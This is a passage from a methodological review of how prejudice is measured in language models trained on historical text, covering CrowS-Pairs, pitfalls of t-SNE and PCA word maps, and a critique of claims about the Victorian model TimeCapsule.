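The third approach compares the probabilities a model gives to two nearly identical sentences, such as "Women are timid by nature" and "Men are timid by nature". *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection, with 1,508 pairs covering nine types of bias. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A model without the stereotypes should score 50. BERT scored 60.5, and two later variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0.

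To avoid rewarding common words, Nangia and colleagues scored only the words that the two sentences share. They blanked out these words one at a time, always leaving "women" or "men" visible, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities. This requires a model like BERT. For left-to-right models, *MASCRDM* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of every token, including the word for the group, which brings the base-rate problem back:

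| Sentence | Group word | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men are timid by nature | −3 | −10 | −13 |
| Women are timid by nature | −5 | −9 | −14 |

In this invented example, the full sentence about men is more probable only because "men" is the more common word. The rest of the sentence is more probable after "women", which matches the stereotype. When the group word comes first, as it does here, leaving it out of the sum fixes the problem. Researchers writing new pairs for a historical model should therefore put the group word first.

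Like WEAT's effect size, the percentage can fail to show a change in a stereotype's strength, so the average difference in log-probability is worth reporting too.

### Why modern benchmarks don't fit old text

Kocur rejected CrowS-Pairs for the Polish models because it expresses contemporary stereotypes in contemporary language, and instead judged text that the models wrote. The same objection applies in English. Workers in the United States wrote the pairs, in categories based on American anti-discrimination rules. One pair is about people in trailer parks and another is about a female astrophysicist. Text from before 1913 contains little or nothing about either, so a model trained on it would choose between the sentences almost arbitrarily. If that brought its score close to 50, the model would look unprejudiced only because the content was unfamiliar.

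The labels also reflect the stereotypes of their own time. A pair based on the stereotype of Asian people as passive, for example, would miss the older stereotype of them as barbaric. A score of 50 is also the wrong target for a historical model, since a faithful one should be as biased as its corpus.

Some pairs are poor tests even for modern models. One compares people from "the Middle East" with people from "the Canada", and a model may give the second a low probability because it is ungrammatical. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) reports that Blodgett and colleagues judged only 3% of the pairs admissible. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated sentences miss bias that builds up over a longer passage, and a Victorian essayist might well have expressed prejudice that way.

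Researchers have had to adapt the collection even for other modern languages, as in *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025). To make a version for 1875, historians would have to change the spelling and also find the period's own stereotypes in documents kept out of the training data, then replace the name of one group with that of another.

### Models of older English

Several BERT-type models of older English already exist, but the main studies of them haven't measured prejudice. In *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English*, Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues (2021) trained models on 47,685 British Library books published between 1760 and 1900, about 5.1 billion tokens. They first trained modern BERT further on books from before 1850, then continued training the resulting model in stages on books from 1850–1875, 1875–1890, and so on to 1900. They tested the models on tasks such as identifying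 which sense of a word a passage uses, but report no test of stereotypes.

These models were made by continued pretraining, so a stereotype found in the 1875–1890 version could come from its own period, from earlier books or from the modern text used to train BERT. Testing the original BERT alongside the four versions would help separate these sources. Hosseini and colleagues also trained static vectors from scratch on the books from before 1850, so bias in that corpus could be measured and compared with bias in the first BERT version.

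MacBERTh avoids the modern starting point because it was trained on about 3.9 billion tokens of text from 1450 to 1950, including early printed books and Hansard. But because a single model covers all five centuries, it can't represent the attitudes of any one decade.

Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov (2024), in *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?*, tested MacBERTh, modern BERT and a BERT model with further training on historical English. They wrote 60 sentences with a blank: 20 typical of Early Modern English, 20 typical of modern English and 20 neutral. They rated each word the models supplied from −1 (old) to 1 (modern), then multiplied each rating by the word's probability and added up the results:

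β = Σ pᵢσᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of a word and σᵢ is its rating. A second score, δ, measures how well the model suits the sentence, whose own rating is ρ:

δ = 1 − |ρ − β| / 2

MacBERTh gave "thou" a 98.7% probability of filling the gap in "Why wilt … be offended by that?", and modern BERT gave it 71.2%. The third model gave it 30.3% and ranked "not" first. In a later workshop version of the study, Cuscito and colleagues replaced the third model with one trained further on British Library books. That model gave "thou" 57.3%. In both versions, MacBERTh was the best fit for the Early Modern sentences, and modern BERT for the modern ones.

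These scores are only a rough measure of period language. One "neutral" sentence, "Have you come … to torment us before the time?", is a lightly modernised verse from the King James Bible. MacBERTh filled the blank with the word used in that Bible, "hither", and got a lower δ for it. Another sentence is about whether "men who are known sexual …" should have a platform. Modern BERT's top suggestion was "orientation", which makes no sense there, but it got a perfect score because all its suggestions were modern words.

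Cuscito and colleagues leave attitudes towards social groups to future work. Their scoring could measure these attitudes if historians rated the words for hostility instead of age. For "The Irish are a … people", β would then be the average hostility of the words the model suggests, and the historians could apply the same ratings to the words that fill that gap in the training text.

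## What can be read from a two-dimensional map of word vectors?

Some evidence about prejudice in word vectors comes from flat maps that show each word as a point. Grigorian and Yaghoobian offer a map of fifty words as evidence that TimeCapsule preserves imperial prejudice, so it matters how far readers can trust such maps.

Nobody can picture a space with hundreds of dimensions, but a two-dimensional map lets a researcher see many words at once and notice groupings that nobody had thought to test for. The map also distorts the distances between words. Fifty words have 1,225 distances between them, and a flat map has only 100 coordinates to reproduce them with. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) notes that eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, whereas at most three can be on a flat map.

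Keeping each word's neighbours close is easier than reproducing every distance, but it is still often impossible. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions required grows with the number of points. They also cite an older result by Reiterman and colleagues, which implies that at least 98% of the possible patterns among fifty points need four or more dimensions. The vectors of real words are more orderly than most of those patterns, which are random, so a map of words can preserve neighbours better than that figure suggests.

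### Two chosen axes

The easiest kind of map to read places each word by its cosines with two semantic axes, for example gender from left to right and class from bottom to top. Each position has a fixed meaning, and a researcher can draw the same plot for the corpus and the model. But two words at the same spot may differ in every other respect, and the plot can't show a prejudice unrelated to either axis.

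When the two axes of a map overlap, the words tend to form a diagonal band. For example, if the gender and class axes have a cosine of 0.5, a vector that points straight along the gender axis also scores 0.5 for class. Readers could attribute the band entirely to the words, although it comes partly from the axes. The caption should therefore give the cosine between the two axes.

*VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) presents a free web tool that rotates the view so that the gender direction runs from left to right. In the paper's example, "nurse" and "receptionist" lie towards the female side and "banker" and "engineer" towards the male side. The tool has four ways of finding the direction, including the difference between the averages of two word lists and the line at right angles to a classifier's boundary. Users can check whether a word's leaning depends on the method.

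### Principal component analysis

Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to find a gender direction from pairs of seed words. Applied to all the words on a map, it chooses both axes. It subtracts the average vector from every word, finds the direction along which the words vary most, and then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation. In symbols, these are the two directions v with the largest values of λ in

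Σv = λv

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, as in whitening, and λ is the variance along v. The share of the variance that the map keeps is the sum of the two largest values of λ divided by the sum of all of them.

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of mapping methods by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), includes a map of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers. The first two components held only 6.6% of the variation, so two paragraphs could be close together on the map and still be very different.

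The largest variation may also reflect something unrelated to prejudice, such as how common the words are. But PCA gives the same map every time, apart from mirror images. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are better suited to that.

### How t-SNE works

The name t-SNE is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The method sacrifices long distances to keep near neighbours together:

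1. For each word i, convert its distances from the other words into probabilities. The vectors x are the full ones, and the sum runs over every word k except i. Close words get high probabilities and distant words get almost none.

   p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

2. Combine the two directions, so that each pair of words has one value. Here n is the number of words.

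   pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

3. Put the words at random positions y near the centre of a flat map, and calculate a similar value for each pair there. The sum runs over all pairs of different words.

   qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

4. Measure the mismatch between the two sets of values with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

   C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log (pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

5. Move every word a little in the direction that reduces C, recalculate q, and repeat. Pairs with p greater than q move together, and pairs with p less than q move apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 rounds.

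Step 3 uses a curve with a heavier tail than the bell curve in step 1. At a map distance of 3, a bell curve such as exp(−d²) has fallen to 0.0001 of its peak, while the heavy-tailed curve is still at 0.1. The map therefore stretches moderate distances between words into wide gaps. Without the heavier tail, moderately different words would crowd into the middle, because a flat map has too little room for them.

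The divergence in step 4 weights the two kinds of error unequally. If a pair has p = 0.1 but the map gives it q = 0.01, close neighbours are too far apart, and the pair adds 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23 to C. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, two unrelated words are too close, and the pair's own term is slightly negative (−0.02). This second error raises C only indirectly, by leaving less of the total q for other pairs. Two words that are close on the map may therefore have little to do with each other.

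The width σᵢ in step 1 depends on a setting called perplexity. The program adjusts σᵢ for each word until

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

If a word's probability is split equally among four neighbours, H is 2 and the perplexity is 4, so the perplexity setting is roughly the effective number of neighbours for each word. Typical values are 5 to 50.

Perplexity is also the name of a score for how well a language model predicts a text (lower is better). Grigorian and Yaghoobian report a score of 37.59 for TimeCapsule on Victorian prose. This is easy to mistake for a t-SNE perplexity setting because it falls within the usual range for that setting.

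UMAP, a newer method based on a similar idea, pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE and so draws tighter clusters.

### What the map gets right and wrong

A t-SNE map is most reliable for showing which points are near neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, and t-SNE preserved the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA was among the best at preserving distances overall. In an experiment with handwritten digits, van der Maaten and Hinton labelled each image by its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.13% on a t-SNE map and 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values. But words rarely divide into distinct groups as neatly as the ten digits do.

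Other features of the map can be meaningless. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer:

- One cluster was ten times as spread out as another, but on the map they looked about the same size.
- In a set of three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this well and lower settings made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the settings they tried worked.
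- At a perplexity of 2, 500 random points formed what looked like dramatic clusters.

Empty space between clusters is just as unreliable. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant c to every squared distance has no effect on the map. The reason is visible in step 1:

exp(−(d² + c) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−c / 2σ²)

The last factor is the same for every word, so it cancels out of the fraction. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the fraction either, because σ scales in proportion.

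This is a serious problem when comparing a model with its corpus. Suppose that words from the same group have a cosine of 0.8 in the corpus vectors and words from different groups have a cosine of 0.2, while in the model the cosines are 0.35 and 0.29. For vectors of length 1, the squared distances are 0.4 and 1.6 in the corpus and 1.30 and 1.42 in the model. Multiplying the corpus's squared distances by 0.1 and adding 1.26 gives the model's, so t-SNE can draw exactly the same map for both. The model has lost nine tenths of the difference between the groups, but the map doesn't show this, and neither does WEAT's effect size.

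A t-SNE map also can't show that a word is unlike all the others. Step 2 guarantees every word a minimum total, so each word ends up fairly close to another. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users separate from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

Two-dimensional maps can exaggerate the divisions between groups. A large American genome project published a UMAP map coloured by volunteers' self-reported race. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, recount that critics objected that its neat clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined. De Bodt and colleagues explain that in genetic maps like this, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A word such as "governess",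 which has ties to both teaching and domestic service, could also be placed inside just one cluster.

### Why fifty words make a fragile map

With fifty words, the range of sensible perplexities is narrow. The value must be below the number of points, so 50 is impossible. At a common default of 30, more than half of the other words count as neighbours, while a very low setting can produce clumps from noise.

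The choice of which words to plot matters even more. A map might show "Irish" with some terms of abuse and some terms of praise. In the full vocabulary, the nearest neighbours of "Irish" might be "Scotch" and "Welsh", but if neither is plotted, "Irish" will still appear near something. If that is "idle", the map will look like evidence of prejudice even if thousands of missing words were closer. Adding or removing one word also changes the probabilities for all the others. Bergam and colleagues built an extreme case with 400 points in two clear clusters, where adding one point at the centre made the clusters disappear from the map. They chose that point to disrupt the map, but a very general word might have a milder effect.

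Van der Maaten and Hinton describe a version of t-SNE that would help, which they used for the digit result above. It displays only a sample of the points but uses all the data to place them. The program links every point to its nearest neighbours, then runs random walks from each displayed point. Each walk follows the links until it reaches another displayed point. The share of walks from point i that end at point j becomes p(j|i). A map of fifty words could use the whole vocabulary this way.

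t-SNE starts from random positions, so different runs can produce different maps, which is another source of error. Van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in running it several times and keeping the best map, because the aim is to see the structure of the data at hand. That is reasonable if "best" means the lowest value of C, but a researcher who wants to show that a model is prejudiced might unintentionally pick the map that looks most prejudiced.

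Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on a cloud of random points, and the maps hardly differed, yet they all showed dense and sparse patches that came from noise. Nylund and colleagues suggest altering the data slightly before each run, by adding a little noise or leaving out some points. For word vectors, retraining on resampled documents would be a stricter version of the same check.

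### A checklist for a bias map

A map of prejudice deserves more trust if its makers do the following:

1. Publish the full word list and explain how they chose it, preferably before drawing any maps.
2. List the ten nearest neighbours of each important word in the full space, taken from the whole vocabulary, and report how many neighbours on the map are also neighbours there.
3. Run the method at least ten times from different starting positions, then again on slightly altered data, and count how often the important pairs end up close together.
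4. Try several settings (perhaps perplexities of 5, 10 and 15 for fifty words) and compare the result with a PCA map.
5. Add randomly chosen control words that are about as common as the words of interest. If "Tuesday" lands as close to "idle" as "Irish" does, the position of "Irish" means little.
6. Report a numerical test on the full vectors, such as WEAT's undivided difference with its permutation test, for both the model and the corpus.

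De Bodt and colleagues advise against using a two- or three-dimensional map to support "definitive scientific statements about the data", and recommend treating it as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. If the map and the test disagree, readers should trust the test.

### Showing bias without flattening the vectors

*WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a tool that avoids t-SNE and similar methods because they lose information, which could inflate or deflate a word's bias score. The tool draws parallel axes, one each for gender, race, religion, age and wealth. Each word appears as a line that crosses every axis at the word's score for that category. The score is a version of relative distance based on cosine. In vectors trained on Google News, the line for "nuns" crosses the axes near the female, white, Christian, old and poor ends.

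Users can also mark the male end of one axis and the Muslim end of another to list the words that lie near both. This finds words associated separately with men and with Muslims, so it can miss a stereotype that applies only to Muslim men. The tool still does more than the Embedding Projector, a general vector viewer that Smilkov, Reif and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ghai and colleagues point out that the Embedding Projector calculates no bias scores, shows only two types of bias at once and allows just one word for each end of a custom axis.

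Parallel axes would also suit a comparison between a model and its corpus. One axis could show each word's score in the corpus and the other its score in the model, with the same whitening applied to both. A level line would mean that a word's two scores agree, and lines that all slope towards zero would mean that the prejudice is weaker in the model. WordBias can also show percentile ranks, but these would hide that difference.

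## Does the Victorian model TimeCapsule preserve its period's prejudices?

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue, mainly from a map of TimeCapsule's word vectors, that the model has kept the prejudices of 1800–1875 about empire and gender. The model very probably has some of these prejudices, since nearly all of its training text comes from those years. But they report no measurement of gender in the model, and they compare its associations about empire with those of a modern model rather than with those in the Victorian text it was trained on.

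### What went into the model

Popular Science describes TimeCapsule as a hobby project by Grigorian, a student at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania. According to *TimeCapsule LLM*, a copy of the project's 2025 description, the first version had 16 million parameters and was trained on about fifty files. The version Popular Science describes has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 136,302 digitised documents from the Internet Archive, an online library. Parliamentary and legal papers are the largest group, at 37% of the documents, followed by periodicals (16%) and medical texts (7%).

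Grigorian and Yaghoobian selected books by date, which presumably let in reprints, so an 1850 edition of an eighteenth-century sermon would count as Victorian. The dates also span 75 years, from before Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 to after it took direct control of India in 1858, so a single model blends the views of several generations. Underwood and colleagues, citing the historian Benjamin Breen, warn that training on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent historical vantage point.

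Grigorian and Yaghoobian set aside 40% of the corpus for validation and testing, then stopped training halfway through a single pass, after about 13 billion tokens, to limit memorisation. Taken literally, this would imply that the model was trained on 30% of the corpus, but 13 billion tokens from 30% of 16 billion words would be an implausible 2.7 tokens per word. The token count fits half of the whole corpus better. Either way, statistics for the full corpus include much text that the model was never trained on.

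The text is also noisy. It contains 112 million different word forms, well over a hundred times as many as the largest English dictionaries list. Some are names and numbers, but most are probably scanning errors. Grigorian and Yaghoobian removed stray control characters and other debris but kept some of the uneven OCR as a record of the archive's condition.

### Counting pronouns and place names

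The article's only figures about gender are pronoun counts from the training corpus, 218 million masculine and 43.7 million feminine, which don't measure the model's output. Grigorian and Yaghoobian write that the model must reproduce this imbalance, but they report no test of whether it does. They could have tested it by having the model write a few million words and counting the pronouns. Even an exact match would show only that the model mentions men more often, not how it portrays women, because a text can mention women constantly and still treat them with contempt.

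The evidence on empire begins with counts of place names, where India (110,859) falls behind London (148,223), England (142,626) and France (114,611) but ahead of Ireland (84,576) and Egypt (80,333). Grigorian and Yaghoobian see an imperial perspective in this ranking and add that distant territories appear mostly as objects of administration, trade, missionary work or war. The second claim may well be right, but name counts can't support it because they leave out the surrounding words. Parliament spent much of the period debating how to govern India, so a corpus with this many parliamentary papers would mention India often, whatever the writers thought of Indians. Countries that Britain didn't rule could also rank high, as France does.

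The place-name counts also look too low. The documents average about 118,000 words and 1,600 masculine pronouns, which is plausible. But "London" appears only about once per document in a largely British corpus, where many title pages alone would include it. The year 1851 appears 357,147 times, more than twice as often as London. Perhaps the program counted place names in only part of the corpus. The ranking could still be right if that part was a random sample, but the figures are not a reliable measure of how often Victorian writers mentioned India.

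### The axis from nature to factory

Two of the article's results do come from the model's vectors. In one, Grigorian and Yaghoobian project "time" onto an axis running from "nature" to "factory". The score is 14.15 in TimeCapsule and 6.67 in BERT, their modern comparison. They conclude that the association between time and factories is 2.1 times as strong in the Victorian model. They report similar differences for two other words:

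- "Value" lies 11.5 units further from "virtue" and towards "commerce".
- "Power" lies 8.8 units further from "authority" and towards "steam".

None of these words concerns prejudice, but Grigorian and Yaghoobian conclude from the results that such models can be "rigorous instruments of sociological measurement", and the argument about empire depends on that conclusion.

A cosine can't exceed 1, so 14.15 must be a raw projection, which grows with the length of the vector. The article doesn't give the lengths. If the vector for "time" had a length of 50 in TimeCapsule and 20 in BERT, the cosines would be 14.15 / 50 = 0.28 and 6.67 / 20 = 0.33, and the modern model would have the stronger association. If the lengths were equal, the ratio between the cosines would still be 2.1. If the program didn't scale the axis to length 1, the scores also depend on how far apart "nature" and "factory" are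 in each model.

Even cosines could mislead, because when a model's word vectors all point in similar directions, every word can get a similar score. If "bread" and "seven" also scored about 14 on the nature–factory axis in TimeCapsule, the score for "time" would not be evidence of any particular association. Projecting a few hundred unrelated words onto the axis would take minutes and show whether this is the case.

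The axis also depends on a single pair of seed words, both ambiguous. In official prose, "nature" often means "kind", as in "papers of this nature". "Factory" could mean a merchants' trading post abroad, such as the East India Company's. The Factory Acts, which limited working hours, would have put "time" and "factory" in the same passages of parliamentary papers. An association from that source would be a real feature of the corpus, but it might largely disappear from a corpus with more novels. Since one model covers the whole period, the result can't show that the association grew stronger as Britain industrialised.

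### The map of fifty words

The main evidence about prejudice is a pair of t-SNE maps of fifty terms from nineteenth-century writing on civilisation and empire. "Progress" lies close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary" on TimeCapsule's map, but close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine" on BERT's. Grigorian and Yaghoobian infer that Victorian writers equated the advance of civilisation with imperial rule, while modern writers connect progress with science and technology.

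The article's text names fewer than a dozen of the fifty terms and doesn't explain how they were chosen. It also omits the layer that supplied the vectors, the sentences (if any) that contained the words, and the t-SNE perplexity setting, and it reports no repeated runs or error ranges. Grigorian and Yaghoobian state that their code is public and that they fixed the random seeds, so other researchers may be able to recover some of the missing details. But a fixed seed only makes one map reproducible. Other seeds might give different neighbours, and with fifty words t-SNE can easily place unrelated ones together.

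The word list matters because "progress" can only appear near words that are on it. If 30 of the other 49 terms concerned empire, four picked at random would all concern empire 13% of the time. With 20 such terms, it would be 2%. But the best evidence in the article is the contrast with BERT, where "progress" had different neighbours among the same terms, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

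The cause of the contrast is much less clear, because the two models differ in so many ways. BERT fills in blanks, while TimeCapsule continues text from left to right, and they split words differently. BERT's training text was mostly Wikipedia, with some self-published novels, so it contained far fewer parliamentary debates and missionary reports. A modern model trained on today's equivalents of those documents might also place "progress" somewhere unexpected. Yakura and colleagues faced the same difficulty when comparing talkie with GPT-5.5, and acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one "in its cutoff alone".

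The BERT models that Hosseini and colleagues trained further on old books provide a partial control. If "progress" moved towards "dominion" in those models as well, differences in design couldn't explain the shift. Their earlier training on modern text would tend to make the shift smaller.

If "progress" is closer to "conquest" in TimeCapsule's full vectors, the reason could still be less sinister than the article suggests. Victorian writers used "progress" for the advance of an army, a disease or a bill through Parliament, and they called a monarch's tour a royal progress. A phrase such as "the progress of his conquests" in a military history puts the two words together without implying that conquest improves anyone. To separate these senses, a researcher could sample a few hundred passages containing both words and have historians count how many present imperial rule as an improvement.

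The map also provides little evidence about prejudice against people. "Progress", "empire" and "missionary" are words for ideas and institutions. The groupings Grigorian and Yaghoobian describe include no names of peoples and no words for women, though they write that the map also shows racial hierarchies and gender asymmetry. A test of racial hierarchy would have to compare where the model places words such as "Bengali", "Zulu" and "Scot" relative to terms of praise and contempt.

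They add that the model's writing reflects the same patterns, but print no examples of this. The published samples are about parish life, an airplane, a computer and the internet. Two literature scholars judged whether 20 passages were genuine or generated, but weren't asked to assess the attitudes in them.

One of those samples shows how easily a reader can find meaning in a weak model's output. Given the word "computer", TimeCapsule wrote about a right lung "enlarged and hypertrophied". Grigorian and Yaghoobian explain this as a path from computing through vital statistics to disease, but they didn't measure any step of that path. The corpus contains 10,121 medical documents, and a model that has learned nothing relevant to a prompt may produce any common kind of text. The researchers could also have tried invented words. If "blonter" produced diseased lungs too, the "computer" sample would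 not be evidence of a path from computing to disease. A single hostile sentence about the Irish would need the same kind of check before it counted as evidence of prejudice.

### An outside test of the model

Luo and colleagues tested whether historical models could recall events from before their cutoffs. They described an event to each model and asked what it was and when it happened. Under the strict criterion, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed criterion required only the detail. They also measured how well each model predicted descriptions of events, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

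| Model | Events tested | Strict | Relaxed | Bits per byte, before cutoff | Bits per byte, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 394 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 576 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie, base | 719 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| talkie, chat version | 719 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 1.320 | 1.870 |

TimeCapsule got no events right under the strict criterion, partly because it is a base model. Talkie's score rose from 2.9% to 34.5% after instruction tuning, so its base version had learned much more than the test showed. But TimeCapsule also did worse than the other two base models, which are both much larger.

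TimeCapsule scored 25.9% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. That is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The passages are in modern English, which puts TimeCapsule at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of them in an older style, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, but they don't report TimeCapsule's score on the rewritten passages.

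TimeCapsule's results on Victorian prose itself are more favourable. Its perplexity there was 37.59, better than GPT-2's 68.83 but worse than the 16.50 of Mistral-7B, a larger modern model. The comparison is rough because the models split text into different tokens. Still, Mistral-7B seems to predict Victorian prose considerably better, which suggests that TimeCapsule failed to learn much of what its training text could teach.

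Weak recall doesn't rule out prejudice, since static word vectors can't recall events at all and still reflect stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to think that TimeCapsule trained for long enough to pick up stereotypes. The study compared stereotypes in modern models with how often the relevant words occurred together in the training text. In the model Pythia, the two were already significantly correlated after 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens. TimeCapsule trained on about three times as many. But in another model, OLMo 2, bias was still rising steeply much later in training, so a model that stopped early could reflect its corpus's stereotypes more weakly.

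### Did modern text get in?

Any modern text in the training data would be another possible source of the model's attitudes. Luo and colleagues report that TimeCapsule, which they describe as a 1.3-billion-parameter model, still produces phrases such as "Digitized by Google". *TimeCapsule LLM* attributes the phrase to an earlier version with 123 million parameters, so the current model may not produce it.

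The scanning notices got into the training text of an earlier version. In *TimeCapsuleLLM-v1-dataset*, which Grigorian posted under the name haykgrigorian for a 700-million-parameter model, three of the ten texts in the preview begin with Google's modern notice about preserving library books. Another of the ten is a volume of *The Photographic News* numbered XXI or higher. The weekly began in 1858 and usually produced one volume a year, so this volume probably dates from 1877 or later, after the model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced a similar leak in their corpus to journals filed under the year their series began.

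Grigorian and Yaghoobian say that no year after 1875 appears in the new corpus, which they take as confirmation that they kept later text out. But later text, such as a notice or a modern preface, need not contain a date. The result is also hard to believe, because numbers such as 1,900 occur in ordinary text as quantities, and scanning errors would turn some earlier dates into later ones. The outside test doesn't help much, because although TimeCapsule recalled none of 1,350 events from after its cutoff, it also recalled almost none from before it.

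Scanning notices contain no views about women or Indians, so they are unlikely to have changed the model's prejudices. Modern introductions to old books would be a bigger concern, since their writers often discuss the books' prejudices. Luo and colleagues note that later social values are especially hard to detect, because a researcher has to draw them out of the model and then judge the answers.

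### What survives, and what would settle it

There is still a fairly strong case that TimeCapsule has some Victorian prejudice. Its training text was overwhelmingly from the period, nobody tuned it to avoid offensive content, and similar models learn associations from their corpora early in training. The map is also at least consistent with what historians know about imperial writing. It is less clear that the model preserves the period's prejudices, because the article doesn't show whether they are weaker or stronger in the model than in its corpus, or whether the model kept hostility towards some groups and lost it for others.

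An experiment to find out could use the documents that Grigorian and Yaghoobian held back for testing, about 27,000 of them:

1. Historians choose the word lists and write down the comparisons before anyone sees a result. For gender, the lists could cover occupations and traits. For empire, they should include names of peoples.
2. Take 500,000 short openings from the held-out documents and have TimeCapsule continue each for 200 words. This gives 100 million words of generated text. The program should pick tokens at the model's own probabilities, because the common practice of favouring likely tokens would exaggerate majority views.
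3. Take the 200 words that actually follow each opening in the documents. The two collections now have the same mix of subjects and kinds of text.
4. Train static vectors on each collection with identical settings, and apply the same tests to both.
5. Repeat the measurement on another 100 million words of held-out text, to see how much two samples of real Victorian print differ from each other.

The same program trains all the vectors, so this method avoids comparing numbers from spaces as different as those of TimeCapsule and BERT. Suppose we measure how much closer "progress" lies to words for empire than to words for invention, and the two samples of real text score 0.10 and 0.12. If the generated text scored 0.11, the model would have preserved the association. A score of 0.03 would mean that it had lost most of the association, and 0.25 would mean that it had strengthened it.

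The vectors should be only part of the test. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no consistent correlation across settings between bias inside a model and bias in its behaviour. Historians should therefore also read a few thousand of the paired continuations, without knowing which are real, and mark the hostile ones.

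Yahia and colleagues used a method that could also test TimeCapsule's probabilities directly. For each pair of sentences, they used PMI to calculate how much more strongly the training text associated the group with the stereotyped word than with its opposite. They then correlated this difference with their model's preference between the sentences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The same correlation for TimeCapsule would show whether the stereotypes that are strongest in the corpus are also strongest in the model. It wouldn't show whether they are equally strong in both, so the size of the model's preferences needs reporting too.

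A single model's results may also be due to chance. When Yahia and colleagues tested ten copies of a Pythia model that differed only in their random seeds, overall scores on a version of CrowS-Pairs varied by 3.94 percentage points, and scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. Researchers would need to test several copies of TimeCapsule, trained with different random seeds, to claim that training on Victorian text generally preserves prejudice against a particular group.

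Showing that TimeCapsule is more prejudiced than a modern model is a separate task. It requires a comparison model with the same design and amount of training, built from recent parliamentary papers, periodicals, medical books and so on, in the same proportions as TimeCapsule's text. Training one would be affordable. TimeCapsule took 118 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* trained GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model, on books from 1880–1914 for an estimated $1,440.

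Outsiders could start without waiting for the developers, because haykgrigorian's public collection, *TimeCapsuleLLM 1800-1875 London*, includes the 1.2-billion-parameter model and 15 gigabytes of texts from the period. This set is about a sixth the size of the corpus in the article, and some of its texts may have been in the training data. Researchers would need a list of the documents the model trained on before they could use the set as held-out text.

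## How often do historical models write prejudiced text?

Grigorian and Yaghoobian printed no examples of prejudiced writing by TimeCapsule and didn't count any. Kocur did both for the Polish models. The results answer two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a leading prompt can draw prejudice out of a model, and how often the model writes it without one. A simple product connects them:

share of passages hostile to a group = share that mention the group × share of those mentions that are hostile

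A leading prompt names the group, so it tests only how often the model's text about that group is hostile. Suppose that 12% of newspaper passages mention Jews and 10% of those mentions are hostile, while 2% of a model's passages mention Jews and 60% of those mentions are hostile. Hostile mentions appear in 1.2% of passages in both cases, but the model's mentions are six times as likely to be hostile. A test of fidelity therefore needs to measure both how often the group is mentioned and how often those mentions are hostile.

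### A leading prompt

Kocur prompted two of the models with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", in the Polish of the period. Both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. The 349-million-parameter model wrote in the style of a population report and made up the statistics. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000, then three lines later put the total number of Jews in the province at 82,000.

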